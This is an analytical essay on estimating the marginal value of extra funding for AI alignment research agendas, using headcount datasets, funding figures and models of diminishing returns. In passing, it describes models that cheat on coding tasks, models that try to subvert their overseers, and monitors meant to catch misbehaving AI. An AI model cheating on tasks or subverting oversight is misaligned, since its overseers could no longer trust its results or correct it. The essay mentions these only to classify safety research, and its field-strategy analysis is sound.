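# From effort counts to marginal-value estimates for AI alignment research agendas

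## What a headcount can and cannot say about the next grant

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. The field divides loosely into agendas, which are lines of research with shared aims or methods. Several organisations usually pursue each agenda at once. In mechanistic reverse engineering, researchers try to recover the algorithm a trained network runs from the network's internals. In chain-of-thought monitoring, they read the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts, looking for signs of misbehaviour. Researchers on emergent misalignment study why a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, also behaves badly in unrelated settings. Those working on heuristic explanations want formal accounts of a network's behaviour that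 fall short of proof but still support estimates of what it will do on untested inputs.

Funders and researchers have to choose among such agendas, and size is one of the few features they can quantify. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) surveys the field agenda by agenda. Its entry for *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, a search for overlooked alignment ideas worth prototyping, gives a theory of change, some names, some papers and an estimate of 15 full-time equivalents. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person working full time, or several part-timers who add up to that. An effort count is an estimate of this kind, in people or money. *More AI safety research and project ideas I haven't seen* (2026) proposes a better source of these counts, a live database of how many people work on each proposed intervention and for how much of their time.

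People often argue for funding an area simply because few people work on it. In his 2025 review of the AI safety landscape, Dickens focused on policy advocacy over technical research primarily because he thought it "much more neglected". That may well be the right choice, but the inference skips a step, and that step matters more when comparing two research agendas.

### Average value and marginal value

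In an invented example, four people work on a small agenda and forty on a large one, and a percentage point of progress is worth the same on either. On the small agenda, the first person solved 5 per cent of the problem and the next three solved 2, 0.8 and 0.2 per cent, for a total of 8 per cent, or 2 per person. On the large agenda, each person has solved 0.5 per cent. The small agenda therefore has four times the average value, meaning the good done by all effort so far divided by the number of people who did it. But if the decline continues, a fifth person on the small agenda might add only 0.05 of a percentage point, while a forty-first person on the large agenda would add another 0.5. A grant pays for the fifth person or the forty-first, so the funder needs to know the marginal value, the extra good done by one more unit of effort, which is ten times higher on the large agenda.

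In global health, the strong record of past vaccination spending is a poor guide to the next donation. According to *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with social impact, expanding childhood vaccination in Sub-Saharan Africa in the 2000s would have saved a life for about $300 in 2025 dollars. Large funders have since taken most of those opportunities. An individual donor now has no obvious way to fund more childhood vaccination, and the cheapest life-saving programmes available cost around $3,000 per life saved.

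The same gap explains why people can agree about two agendas and still disagree about which has priority. Cotton-Barratt (2016) illustrates this with two gold-mining sites, one with a little gold that is easy to dig out and another with a lot that takes work. The first miner should go to the easy site and the next ten to the rich one. So "this agenda ought to have fifty people" and "the next hire should go to this agenda" are separate claims, and evidence for one need not support the other.

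### Three ratios

Nobody can look up the marginal value of a year of research. The usual way round this is to break it into three factors that people find easier to estimate. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines the factors so that they multiply, and EA Forum's *ITN framework*, an encyclopaedia entry on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, writes them out as ratios. Importance is the good done per percentage point of the problem solved. Tractability is the percentage points solved per one per cent increase in effort. Neglectedness is the percentage increase in effort that one extra person or dollar brings. Multiplied together, the middle terms cancel:

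$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{\% solved}} \times \frac{\text{\% solved}}{\text{\% more effort}} \times \frac{\text{\% more effort}}{\text{extra person}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra person}}$$

Suppose an agenda has 20 FTEs, solving its whole problem would be worth 1,000 units of good, and 1 per cent more effort would solve another 0.05 of a percentage point of the problem. Each percentage point solved is then worth 10 units. A twenty-first FTE raises effort by 5 per cent, so the marginal value of that person is 10 × 0.05 × 5 = 2.5 units.

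The factorisation, which Cotton-Barratt himself called "mathematically trivial", holds for any agenda and any relation between effort and progress. The effort count appears only in the third ratio, neglectedness, which is one divided by the count. Suppose a second agenda has 40 FTEs and the same importance. Its neglectedness is 2.5 per cent, half that of the first. Its marginal value is also half as large only if its tractability at 40 people equals the first agenda's, which we can't determine from the count.

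| | 20 people | 40 people, tractability unchanged | 40 people, each solving as much as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance (units per point) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tractability (points per 1% more effort) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Neglectedness (% more effort per person) | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Marginal value (units per person) | 2.5 | 1.25 | 2.5 |

Holding tractability at 0.05 assumes logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of effort produces the same amount of progress. Under that assumption, the smaller agenda scores twice as high as the larger one, exactly matching the ratio of their headcounts. The last column instead assumes that each person solves a quarter of a percentage point of the problem, however many colleagues they have. Increasing a 40-person agenda by one per cent adds 0.4 of a person, which solves 0.1 of a percentage point. The larger agenda therefore has twice the tractability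 of the smaller one but half the neglectedness, and these cancel, so headcount doesn't affect the score.

*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) shows algebraically how tractability depends on the relationship between effort and progress. If progress is *a* times the logarithm of effort, tractability is the constant *a*. If progress equals effort, tractability equals effort too, so a problem becomes "more tractable" just because more people have joined, which is an odd use of the word. On this account, a low headcount favours an agenda only where returns diminish.

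80,000 Hours thinks that returns normally diminish, most likely logarithmically, because people take the best opportunities first. Its guide makes an exception for issues with fewer than 100 people working on them, where returns may still be increasing. An agenda with 15 FTEs is well below that threshold.

A fair objection to using three ratios is that anyone who knows the headcount and what one per cent more effort would solve can work out directly what one more person would solve. The best defence is that researchers can at least argue about what would happen if an agenda doubled, whereas they usually have no answer when asked what another $1,000 would solve. This defence works only if they have the agenda's present size in mind. Someone who gives every agenda the same tractability by default has unknowingly assumed logarithmic returns, and the resulting ranking is importance divided by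 headcount. *Against neglectedness*, an essay on 80,000 Hours' version of the framework, argues that neglectedness is given too much weight with too little justification. On the arithmetic above, that justification has to come from the tractability estimate.

MacAskill and colleagues also propose a replacement for neglectedness, called leverage, that does not presuppose diminishing returns. Leverage is the progress that the next unit of work would make, divided by the average progress per unit over the entire job. If a problem needs 400 person-years of work, the average is a quarter of a percentage point per person-year; if the next person-year would solve half a point, leverage is 2. With linear returns, leverage stays at 1 throughout, so the count is correctly treated as irrelevant. Leverage fixes the logic of the argument from neglect, but calculating it requires an estimate of the total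 work needed, and nobody has a good one for alignment.

### Where the framework came from

Holden Karnofsky developed the three factors around 2013 to choose between whole causes. He did so at GiveWell Labs, a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell that later became the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and is now called Coefficient Giving. GiveWell had shifted its search from the best charity or project to the best cause, and wanted causes where philanthropic funding was unusually low relative to their importance and tractability (GiveWell, 2013).

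A year later, Karnofsky's *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas* listed importance, tractability and crowdedness as separate headings, with no formula. He thought he could sort policy areas into enormously important, reasonably important and relatively unimportant, but had limited confidence even in that. He also wrote that tractability can't be assessed in isolation from crowdedness, a dependence quantified in the table above.

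The formula comes from *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014), which estimates what an extra dollar of research is worth when nobody knows how hard the problem is. Let *B* be the benefit of having the solution a year sooner and *z* the total spent on the problem so far. If an extra dollar raises the chance of a solution this year by *k*/*z*, where *k* is a constant, its expected benefit is *kB*/*z*. Cotton-Barratt matched *B* to scale, 1/*z* to neglectedness and *k* to tractability.

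For a rough estimate of the value of nuclear fusion research, Cotton-Barratt used a variant with this year's spending in place of *z*. He put spending at $5 billion a year, the benefit of a solution at $1,000 billion a year, and the chance of success at one half by the time cumulative spending reaches a hundred times the total so far. That gives 0.5 × 1,000 / (5 × 4.6), where 4.6 is the natural logarithm of 100, or about $22 of benefit per dollar. He took the match with the informal three-factor model as some evidence that the model was robust. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, at least for the neglectedness term, because the 1/*z* comes from the assumption about *k*/*z*, which is again an assumption of logarithmic returns.

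80,000 Hours then turned the factors into scores. In February 2017 it replaced its qualitative rating of solvability, its name for tractability, with the share of a problem that doubling the resources would solve. The framework began at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, whose *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025) describes the three criteria as proxies for cost-effectiveness. Over the past decade, the grantmaker has come to put significantly more weight on importance, and it will fund work in a crowded area if the area matters enough.

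### From causes to agendas

GiveWell defined a cause roughly as a set of problems whose people and organisations are likely to interact, and which an evaluator can judge only with knowledge of overlapping subjects. By that definition, alignment research is one cause and its agendas are parts of it. 80,000 Hours says its questions can also compare projects within an area, such as research into malaria and research into HIV. But those are distinct diseases, while alignment agendas have no such clear boundaries. The *Research Agendas* page on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field's discussion happens, applies the term even to work that someone merely believes would be valuable for others to do. A researcher can therefore name an agenda before anybody works on it, and its neglectedness is then one divided by zero, which has no finite value. 80,000 Hours guards against extreme scores by assuming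 that at least $1 million goes to any problem until a thorough search shows otherwise. That minimum is sensible for a cause, but it might equal an agenda's entire funding.

An exchange in June 2026 shows how much a headcount depends on which work is included. Nguyen and peterbarnett (2026), in *PSA*, wrote that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI. They listed the Alignment Research Center (a small theoretical group), probably a newly announced organisation called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and scattered academics and independents. One commenter put the number doing direct alignment work at "a few hundred people" by including mechanistic interpretability, techniques for supervising stronger models, the science of how models generalise, and red teaming. Nobody in the exchange disputed where people worked. The narrower definition includes the Alignment Research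 Center, where heuristic explanations originated. Under that definition, chain-of-thought monitoring is something that might help, and research on understanding misalignment "maybe should partially count".

Where we draw an agenda's boundary doesn't change its marginal value as long as all three ratios use the same boundary. If we split the 20-person agenda from the worked example into two equal halves, each has ten people and half the problem. Neglectedness doubles to 10 per cent, importance falls to 5 units per point, tractability stays at 0.05, and the marginal value is still 2.5. But if an advocate counts only the ten people in one half and credits them with the importance of the whole, the marginal value doubles to 5 merely through relabelling. 80,000 Hours warns that importance and neglectedness have to be assessed together for this reason, and that a motivated person can make a problem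 look more or less pressing by redefining it. This mistake is easy to make when comparing agendas, because the case for importance tends to be about alignment in general while the headcount covers only one part of it.

Causes also differ in size far more than agendas do. By 80,000 Hours' figures, the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and under $100 million on tackling factory farming, which is more than a thousandfold difference. A crude method can handle gaps that large. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking only when the combined scores imply about a hundredfold difference, and it treats anything up to about thirtyfold as a close call. If alignment research employs a few hundred people in total, two agendas might have ten and sixty people, a sixfold difference.

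### The steps of the calculation

1. Fix the boundary of each agenda and count the effort inside it, in FTEs or in money.
2. Choose a curve that links effort to progress, and give a reason for it.
3. Estimate importance and tractability for the same boundary.
4. Multiply the three ratios to get a marginal value for each agenda, and rank the agendas.
5. Vary each input by as much as it could plausibly be wrong, and see whether the order changes.
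6. Before making a grant, check how much of it would only replace money or people that the agenda would have had anyway.

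## Preparing the count

Two public datasets from 2025 count the people working on alignment research. One sorts them by employer and the other by agenda. A funder who wants to estimate how neglected an agenda is has to choose between the datasets, correct the entries that are plainly wrong, and decide how to count people who work on an agenda part of the time or without using its name.

### Two public datasets

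*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) lists about 70 organisations that do technical AI safety research, with a founding year, a single research category and an estimated number of FTEs for each. Organisations still active had 620 FTEs in the first version of the list and 604 after corrections. To estimate each organisation's FTEs, McAleese looked at its team page, LinkedIn and recent publications, then made what he called an "intuitive guess". At the big AI companies, he tried to include only teams that work full-time on technical safety. He acknowledged as a weakness that this leaves out engineers who split their time between safety and ordinary model development.

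The research group Arb started from agendas instead when it compiled *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. According to its *Methodology* page, shared aims, shared methods, or ties between leaders and collaborators can define an agenda. Arb's team gathered about 3,300 candidate links, mostly from the year to 30 November 2025, filtered them with a language model and then by hand, and divided some 70 agendas among themselves. They spent about two hours on each entry and asked 50 technical researchers to quickly check entries in their own specialisms. Most entries have an FTE figure, usually a range, but debate, agent foundations and character training have none. Arb explains how the team found its links but not how anyone arrived at a range. It had not published a 2026 edition by early December 2026.

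The review gives ranges for mechanistic reverse engineering, chain-of-thought monitoring, emergent misalignment and heuristic explanations, and they differ enough in size to serve as a running example.

| Agenda | FTEs in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* | Geometric mean | Nearest figure from McAleese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | 100–200 | 141 | 122, for all of interpretability |
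| Chain-of-thought monitoring | 10–100 | 32 | 4, for one organisation |
| Emergent misalignment | 10–50 | 22 | No category; Truthful AI has 3 |
| Heuristic explanations | 1–10 | 3 | No category; the Alignment Research Center has 4 |

The geometric mean is the square root of the product of the low and high ends. For chain-of-thought monitoring it is 32, about three times the low end and a third of the high end. The ordinary average, 55, is more than five times the low end but over half the high end. An estimate that is too low by a factor of three distorts neglectedness as much as one that is too high by the same factor, and the geometric mean treats the two alike.

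The datasets disagree most about chain-of-thought monitoring. McAleese puts only one organisation in that category, Geodesic, with 4 FTEs. Arb names researchers at Aether, another small group, and lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as funders of the work. McAleese also lists these four, but puts Aether and OpenAI under "LLM safety", Anthropic under interpretability and Google DeepMind under miscellaneous research. His figure of 4 therefore covers only the staff of an organisation that specialises in the agenda. Adding one person raises effort by 25 per cent if the agenda has 4 people, but by about 3 per cent if it has 32. Arb's ranges are wide, but they are the better starting point for comparing agendas because they refer to agendas rather than to the organisations that specialise in them.

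### Counting money instead

Money is a more complete measure than headcount because it covers compute as well as salaries, but no funder publishes a breakdown of its alignment grants by agenda. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the grantmaker committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding combined. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and it committed as much in August 2026 alone as in all of 2025.

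Even the totals depend on which funds and grants are counted. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest by a charitable funding platform, gives a 2025 total of $409 million for Coefficient Giving, combining $324 million from its AI fund and $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving's own figure is $351 million, which is more than the AI fund's total but less than the combined total. Its public grants database also leaves out some very large grants, including $160 million to an organisation called Resolution and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a group that works on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned.

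Two attempts to sort grants by subject use categories much broader than agendas. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorts the 89 organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for money in 2025 by cause, and puts all of alignment under one cause. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* (2026) quotes an older analysis of Coefficient Giving's grants, which found $28 million of technical safety grants in 2024, with 68 per cent going to evaluations and benchmarking. That is about $19 million for one research area, which includes none of the four agendas in the running example.

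Arb chose not to collate funding figures for 2025. Its review gives an amount for only one of the four agendas, emergent misalignment, which received more than $1 million from Coefficient Giving. $1 million split among 10 to 50 FTEs is $20,000 to $100,000 each, which is unlikely to cover everybody's salary and compute, so other money must be paying for part of the work.

Philanthropic grants would be a misleading proxy for total funding because they make up a different share of each agenda's funding. The big AI companies pay for chain-of-thought monitoring out of their own budgets. A funder who added up charitable grants would find some money for emergent misalignment and hardly any for chain-of-thought monitoring, and might conclude that nobody was working on chain-of-thought monitoring. Headcounts have a milder version of this problem because outsiders can see a non-profit's team page more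 easily than a company's internal assignments.

The funding figures suggest that the 2025 headcounts are quickly going out of date. Arb's methodology page puts the field's growth at around 20 per cent a year, but the largest funder's commitments are on course to nearly triple between 2025 and 2026. McAleese had Redwood Research at 10 FTEs in 2025, and a grant of $35 million a year can pay for many more. Research fellowships also add to the count. They expected 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, and if each fellow spends three months on research, that adds up to 500 to 625 FTEs, about as many as McAleese's whole list. If every agenda grew at the same rate, the ratio between any two would stay the same, but one large grant, or a fellowship cohort concentrated on a fashionable topic, would change it. Before relying on a count from 2025, a funder should check who has hired since.

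### Errors in the entries

Some errors in the data are clerical. The first version of McAleese's list included Apart Research twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. After a reader noticed, McAleese replaced them with a single row of 30. The rows of the corrected list add up to 629, including organisations that have closed, but the printed total is still 645.

Readers also disputed some of McAleese's staff counts. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, put its technical staff at 18 FTEs. McAleese's estimate was 10, and the corrected version still uses that figure. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, while McAleese estimated 30.

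The most serious problem for a comparison of agendas is assigning a whole organisation to a single category. McAleese filed all 40 of Anthropic's FTEs under interpretability. Arb lists thirteen safety teams at the company, including one for interpretability and others for control, model character and stress-testing alignment methods. McAleese's interpretability category has 122 FTEs with Anthropic and 82 without it. Under logarithmic returns, removing Anthropic raises interpretability's estimated marginal value by 122/82 − 1, or 49 per cent. The right correction is smaller because some of the 40 do work on interpretability. If half of them do, the count is 102 and the increase is 20 per cent.

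Arb avoids this problem by allowing people and papers to appear under several agendas, but that makes double counting likely. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, is listed under five of the fourteen agendas in the review's interpretability section. Two of the five, "pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability", have the same ten names and the same range of 30 to 60 FTEs. One of the ten is Dario Amodei, who presumably has little time for either agenda because he runs Anthropic. The section's fourteen figures add up to between about 380 and 930 FTEs, three to eight times McAleese's 122. Some of that gap must be academics and company staff whom McAleese missed, but some is probably the same people counted several times.

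The remedy is to divide each person's time among the agendas they work on. Someone who spends two days a week on reverse engineering and three on lie detection adds 0.4 FTE to the first and 0.6 to the second. For an agenda with 20 or 30 people, a funder could write to them and ask how they split their time. That would take slightly longer than Arb's two hours per entry, but the staff time would cost little compared with the grant.

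One of McAleese's readers suspected a much larger undercount. In 2022, McAleese estimated that fewer than 50 people had been doing technical safety research in 2016, but his 2025 data put that figure above 100. The reader argued that if each update finds people who had already been working for years, the 2025 total is probably also too low, by 50 to 100 per cent.

But a change of method accounts for that revision. In 2022, McAleese assumed that each organisation grew in a straight line from one person at its founding. In 2025, he gave each organisation its present size in every year since its founding, which credits Google DeepMind with 30 safety researchers in 2010. The organisations on his list that existed in 2016 add up to 108 FTEs under the 2025 method but about 34 under the 2022 method, which is no higher than he thought at the time. The upward revision is therefore weak evidence of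 how many people the 2025 list is missing.

There are better reasons to suspect an undercount. Insiders' figures are higher than McAleese's by 80 per cent for the Center for Human-Compatible AI and by at least a third for Google DeepMind. These gaps are probably not typical, since people have more reason to write in when a list undercounts their own group. The list also includes few Chinese institutes and few university researchers who belong to no safety organisation. An undercount of 50 per cent is therefore quite believable, but it would be larger for agendas with many academics than for those concentrated in a few non-profits.

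The largest discrepancy comes from whether to count iterative alignment, Arb's name for improving a model's behaviour by optimising its outputs. This is the everyday job of post-training teams at most AI companies, and the review puts it at more than 500 FTEs "in some sense". Counting it would nearly double McAleese's total for the entire field. The same question arises for borderline work in the four agendas. For example, a post-training engineer may read a model's reasoning to find out why it is cheating on coding tasks, then fix the training environment. Whether this counts as chain-of-thought monitoring depends on how the agenda is defined, and the count has to use the same definition as the importance estimate.

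### One boundary for importance and effort

With chain-of-thought monitoring, a mismatch between the boundaries for importance and effort can inflate marginal value many times over. The agenda appeals to people because it might catch AI systems misbehaving before they do harm. Suppose a funder scores its importance as the value of solving that whole problem, then divides by the 32 FTEs in the table. But other agendas in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* address the same problem:

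- Safeguards, meaning classifiers and monitors that block harmful outputs, have at least 100 FTEs.
- Monitoring of concepts inside the network, such as signs of deception in its internal activity, has 50 to 100.
- Lie and deception detectors have 10 to 50.
- Control, which looks for ways to get useful work from a model that is trying to subvert its overseers, has 5 to 50.

If we count 100 FTEs for safeguards and use geometric means for the rest, about 240 FTEs work on the whole problem. Dividing the problem's importance by 32 instead of 240 makes the estimate of marginal value 7.6 times too high. If the funder used McAleese's figure of 4 FTEs, the estimate would be 60 times too high.

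To be consistent, the funder can either keep the broad problem and count all 240 people, or keep the 32 and reduce importance to what chain-of-thought monitoring could achieve by itself. If the grant is for chain-of-thought monitoring, the narrow version is more useful because it makes the funder ask how much of the problem the approach could ever solve. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning cannot catch misbehaviour that leaves no trace there, however many people work on the monitor. The easiest way to keep effort and importance consistent is to decide first which work counts as effort, and then ask what that work would accomplish if it succeeded completely.

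A new agenda can also look more crowded than it is. Emergent misalignment is a recent finding about an old question, how a model's training carries over to situations it was not trained on. A funder who counted everyone who has ever studied generalisation in neural networks would overlook the cheap experiments that the finding has only just made possible. Counting only papers with "emergent misalignment" in the title would miss people who study the same effect under other names. The count should cover only work on the new opportunities, and importance should cover only what those opportunities are worth.

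### Effort that no headcount shows

Plenty of useful work happens outside organisations and papers that call themselves AI safety. ICLR and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted about 1,000 AI safety papers in 2026, based on a language model's classification of titles and abstracts. Only about one in six of those with available text had a traceable link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. A list of organisations will miss most of the people who wrote the rest. Arb searched more widely, for papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract and for everything by about 120 safety researchers, but this could still miss an academic who uses none of those terms and isn't among the 120.

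A method from 2020 handles such work with a discount factor. Let *C* be the share of academic AI research that aims at making systems more capable and *S* the share that aims at making present systems safe. Let *c* be the fraction of capability work that also helps with present-day safety, and *l* the fraction of present-day safety work that also helps with aligning much more advanced systems. The share of academic research that is relevant to alignment is then

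$$(C \times c + S) \times l$$

Multiplying by the number of academics gives the number of relevant researchers. The last step is to multiply that number by the value of a year of adjacent work relative to a year of dedicated work. In 2020 the estimate used 84,000 to 103,000 academics working on AI and an 80 per cent discount, so five years of adjacent work counted as one year of dedicated work.

With 90,000 academics and invented values for the other inputs (*C* at 90 per cent, *S* and *c* both at 2 per cent, *l* at 10 per cent), the relevant share is 0.38 per cent, or 342 people. After the 80 per cent discount, they count as 68 FTEs. If *l*, which nobody has measured, is 30 per cent instead, the total is 205 FTEs.

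The discount is even more contentious. Some alignment researchers think the core problems need people who are trying to solve them, and that academics with other aims will rarely help. If so, the discount might be as high as 98 per cent, and the 342 people would count as 7 FTEs. If intentions hardly matter, it might be 10 per cent, and they would count as 308. The case for a smaller discount is that academia has far more senior researchers, who can train students and influence policy as well as publish. These benefits are real but hard to attribute to any one agenda.

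A single discount for the whole of academia is also too crude for comparing agendas. Reverse engineering is related to explainable AI, a large field that mostly produces after-the-fact explanations of a model's decisions to win users' trust. Critics think over 90 per cent of this work has little value for understanding how a network computes its outputs. Still, if 1,000 academics worked on explainability and 5 per cent of their effort carried over, that would add 50 FTEs to reverse engineering's 141, an increase of about a third. The count for heuristic explanations would barely change, because there is little related academic work beyond that of a few interested complexity theorists.

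A funder may instead count only direct effort and account for outside work in the tractability estimate. If outsiders do most of the work on an agenda, a one per cent increase in its few dedicated researchers will add fewer percentage points to the share of the problem solved. Outside work can be included in either the count or the tractability estimate, as long as the funder treats every agenda the same way, but including it in both would penalise an agenda twice.

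AI agents that do research make headcount an even weaker measure of effort. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) observes that developers have started to use AI to speed up AI development, and alignment researchers can use the same tools. Arb's table of the big AI companies gives the safety team's share of all staff, which is under 5 per cent at every company, with the label "Not counting the AIs". An agent that runs experiments overnight adds effort but no FTE. Headcounts would still give the right ratios of effort between agendas if agents helped every agenda equally, but agents probably help more where a program can check the result and where the researchers can afford a lot of compute. Twenty people whose agents triple their output do as much as 60 people without agents, so their agenda gets more effort than one with 40 people and no agents. To account for this difference,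 a funder needs each agenda's spending on compute and model access alongside its headcount.

### Stock and yearly flow

A headcount measures a flow of effort, because 50 FTEs supply 50 person-years of work a year. The stock of effort is the total person-years spent on the agenda so far. Cotton-Barratt's general formula uses the stock, while his fusion estimate uses the flow. Comparisons of alignment agendas nearly always use the flow because that is the figure people have.

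With steady growth, the stock follows from the flow. If an agenda now has *E* FTEs and has grown at a continuous rate *g*, then *t* years ago it had *E* × e^(−*gt*) FTEs. Adding up all the past years gives

$$\int_0^\infty E\,e^{-gt}\,dt = \frac{E}{g}$$

The continuous rate *g* is the natural logarithm of one plus the annual growth rate. McAleese's figure for growth in technical safety FTEs is 21 per cent a year, which gives a *g* of 0.191. An agenda with 50 FTEs that has grown at this rate has a stock of about 262 person-years. If it has doubled every year instead, *g* is 0.693 and the stock is about 72 person-years. One more person-year adds 0.4 per cent to the larger stock and 1.4 per cent to the smaller. So two agendas with the same headcount can differ by a factor of 3.6 in neglectedness once we count past work.

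The growth rate needs as much care as the headcount. McAleese projected each organisation's present size back to its founding year, which overstated the early numbers and understated growth. He estimated about 50 FTEs for 2015, but agreed that this was too high when a reader who had been in the field at the time recalled 30 people at most. Growth from 30 in 2015 to 604 in 2025 is 35 per cent a year. At that rate, the whole field's stock is about 2,000 person-years, compared with nearly 3,200 at 21 per cent.

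In the running example, switching from flow to stock matters most for emergent misalignment. The agenda began in early 2025, so the formula, which assumes a long history of steady growth, doesn't apply to it. If its headcount rose evenly from zero to 22 over about a year, its stock at the end of that year was 11 person-years. Reverse engineering, with 141 FTEs and growth of 21 per cent, would have a stock of about 740 person-years. The ratio of reverse engineering to emergent misalignment is 6 to 1 by headcount and more than 60 to 1 by stock.

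The figure of 740 is probably too high. All the organisations in McAleese's interpretability category date from 2021 or later. Multiplying each one's FTEs by its age in 2025 gives 284 person-years, less than half the 640 the formula gives for the same 122 FTEs. This leaves out earlier work and most academics, but it suggests that interpretability has grown much faster than 21 per cent a year. If reverse engineering's stock is too high by the same proportion, its ratio to emergent misalignment falls to about 30 to 1, which is still five times the ratio of headcounts.

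Which figure a funder should use depends on why returns diminish. If earlier researchers have already taken the easy results, the stock is the right measure, because those results stay taken after the researchers leave. If instead people get in each other's way, by running the same experiments or competing for the same mentors and compute, the right measure is the number of people working now. The stock can also exaggerate how much of an agenda is used up. Interpretability researchers spent years on sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a network's internal activity into separate concepts, and in 2025 Google DeepMind's team gave the tool lower priority after disappointing results. Those person-years remain in the stock, but they have used up few of the opportunities for someone with a different method.

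## Choosing a curve that links effort to progress

A funder with an effort count for each agenda still needs a curve that links effort to progress. The usual choice is logarithmic, and Cotton-Barratt gave two arguments for it, one for a single problem of unknown difficulty and one for a field of many problems.

### A single problem of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt models a research problem as having a fixed difficulty *D*. Spending *D* units of resources solves it completely, and spending less achieves nothing. Nobody can estimate the difficulty of writing down a concrete description of human values even to within a factor of ten, though anyone can roughly estimate the cost of giving every child a laptop. For problems this uncertain, his rule of thumb is that no tenfold range of difficulties should have more than a 30 per cent chance of containing *D*.

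Someone this unsure has beliefs that form a wide, smooth hump on a logarithmic scale. Cotton-Barratt replaces the hump with a flat box running from *a*, the lowest plausible difficulty, to *b*, the highest. The effort needed is then equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between *a* and *b*, and the chance of success by effort *x* is the share of the box to the left of *x*:

$$P(x) = \frac{\ln(x/a)}{\ln(b/a)}$$

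The slope of this curve is the chance that one more unit of effort solves the problem:

$$\frac{dP}{dx} = \frac{1}{x\,\ln(b/a)}$$

Suppose an agenda needs between 10 and 100,000 person-years. That range covers four orders of magnitude with a 25 per cent chance in each, so it passes the 30 per cent test. The logarithm of *b*/*a* is 9.21, and each doubling of effort adds 0.693/9.21, or about 7.5 percentage points, whether from 50 to 100 person-years or from 5,000 to 10,000. The next person-year adds 0.11 percentage points when *x* is 100 and 0.011 percentage points when *x* is 1,000.

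These figures describe what a funder should believe before anyone starts work. If an agenda has had 100 person-years of work without success, the funder can rule out every difficulty below 100 and spread the probability over the remaining difficulties. The chance of success per extra person-year becomes 1/(*x* ln(*b*/*x*)), which is 0.14 percentage points at 100 person-years and 0.022 at 1,000. The less-worked agenda's advantage falls from 10 times to 6.7 times, because unsuccessful work has brought the other agenda closer to its assumed upper limit.

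That correction depends on the funder believing in the upper limit. If the funder starts with an even chance that no amount of work would succeed, a long run of failure is also evidence that the agenda is hopeless, and the advantage rises again to 8.6. Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail and no upper limit, and gives an advantage of exactly 10. He thinks people may find it easier to guess the limits of the box than the shape of the Pareto tail. The choice among these versions matters little for comparing agendas, because they all give an advantage between about 7 and 10.

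In these formulas, *x* is the effort accumulated to date, so using this year's headcounts would understate the gap between reverse engineering and emergent misalignment by a factor of about five.

The box is also a poor fit when someone knows a lower or upper bound on the difficulty. If a project includes 1,000 units of routine work on top of a research question, it can't be finished with less than 1,000 units of effort, and the chance of success may be concentrated just above that figure. If a slow but reliable method would take 100,000 units, the distribution has a spike there, and returns are roughly logarithmic only below it. An alignment agenda has a lower bound of this kind if researchers have to build expensive infrastructure before they can test its main idea.

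### A field of many problems

Some agendas consist of dozens of separate questions, and no single answer would complete them. For these, Cotton-Barratt proposed a "law of logarithmic returns", under which total progress in an area with many different kinds of problems tends to grow with the logarithm of the resources invested. The curve here describes actual progress as well as the progress a funder expects beforehand.

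Imagine ten problems that take one person-year each, ten that take 10 and ten that take 100, all equally valuable. If researchers start with the easiest, the first ten solutions take 10 person-years, the next ten take 100 and the last ten take 1,000. Every tenfold increase in effort brings the same number of solutions. This result holds only if difficulties are spread evenly over several orders of magnitude, benefits don't depend much on difficulty, and no single discovery is worth far more than the next biggest.

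Researchers don't usually know which problems are easiest, so Cotton-Barratt checked two other ways of choosing what to work on. Researchers with perfect knowledge would start with the problems that have the best ratio of benefit to cost, and returns would still be roughly logarithmic over the middle of the range. Those with no knowledge might work on everything in parallel. He modelled this parallel approach in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 per cent harder than the one before. The marginal return fell by a factor of about 4 between 200 and 1,000 units of investment, instead of the 5 that a logarithmic curve predicts. It fell by a factor of only 1.4 between 1,000 and 2,000 units, instead of 2.

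The shortfall arises because researchers have fewer problems left to divide their time among. With 200 problems instead of 100, the second of those factors was 1.9, close to the prediction. Cotton-Barratt doubts that the effect matters much in practice, since work in a field usually raises new questions. But a narrow agenda with few questions could well behave like the 100-problem version near its end.

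In *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015), Cotton-Barratt supports the theory with data on drug approvals, experience curves (the fall in a product's cost as total production grows), quality of life and historical research progress. His 2014 overview of the project, *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research*, describes the law as a reasonable first approximation.

Drug approvals show the pattern most clearly. For decades, companies spent ever more on research while the yearly number of new drugs changed little. Logarithmic returns would produce this result, because if cumulative effort grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly and output per year stays constant. According to the OECD essay collection *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell about a hundredfold between 1950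 and 2010. That number has since risen modestly, though each new drug now has fewer eligible patients.

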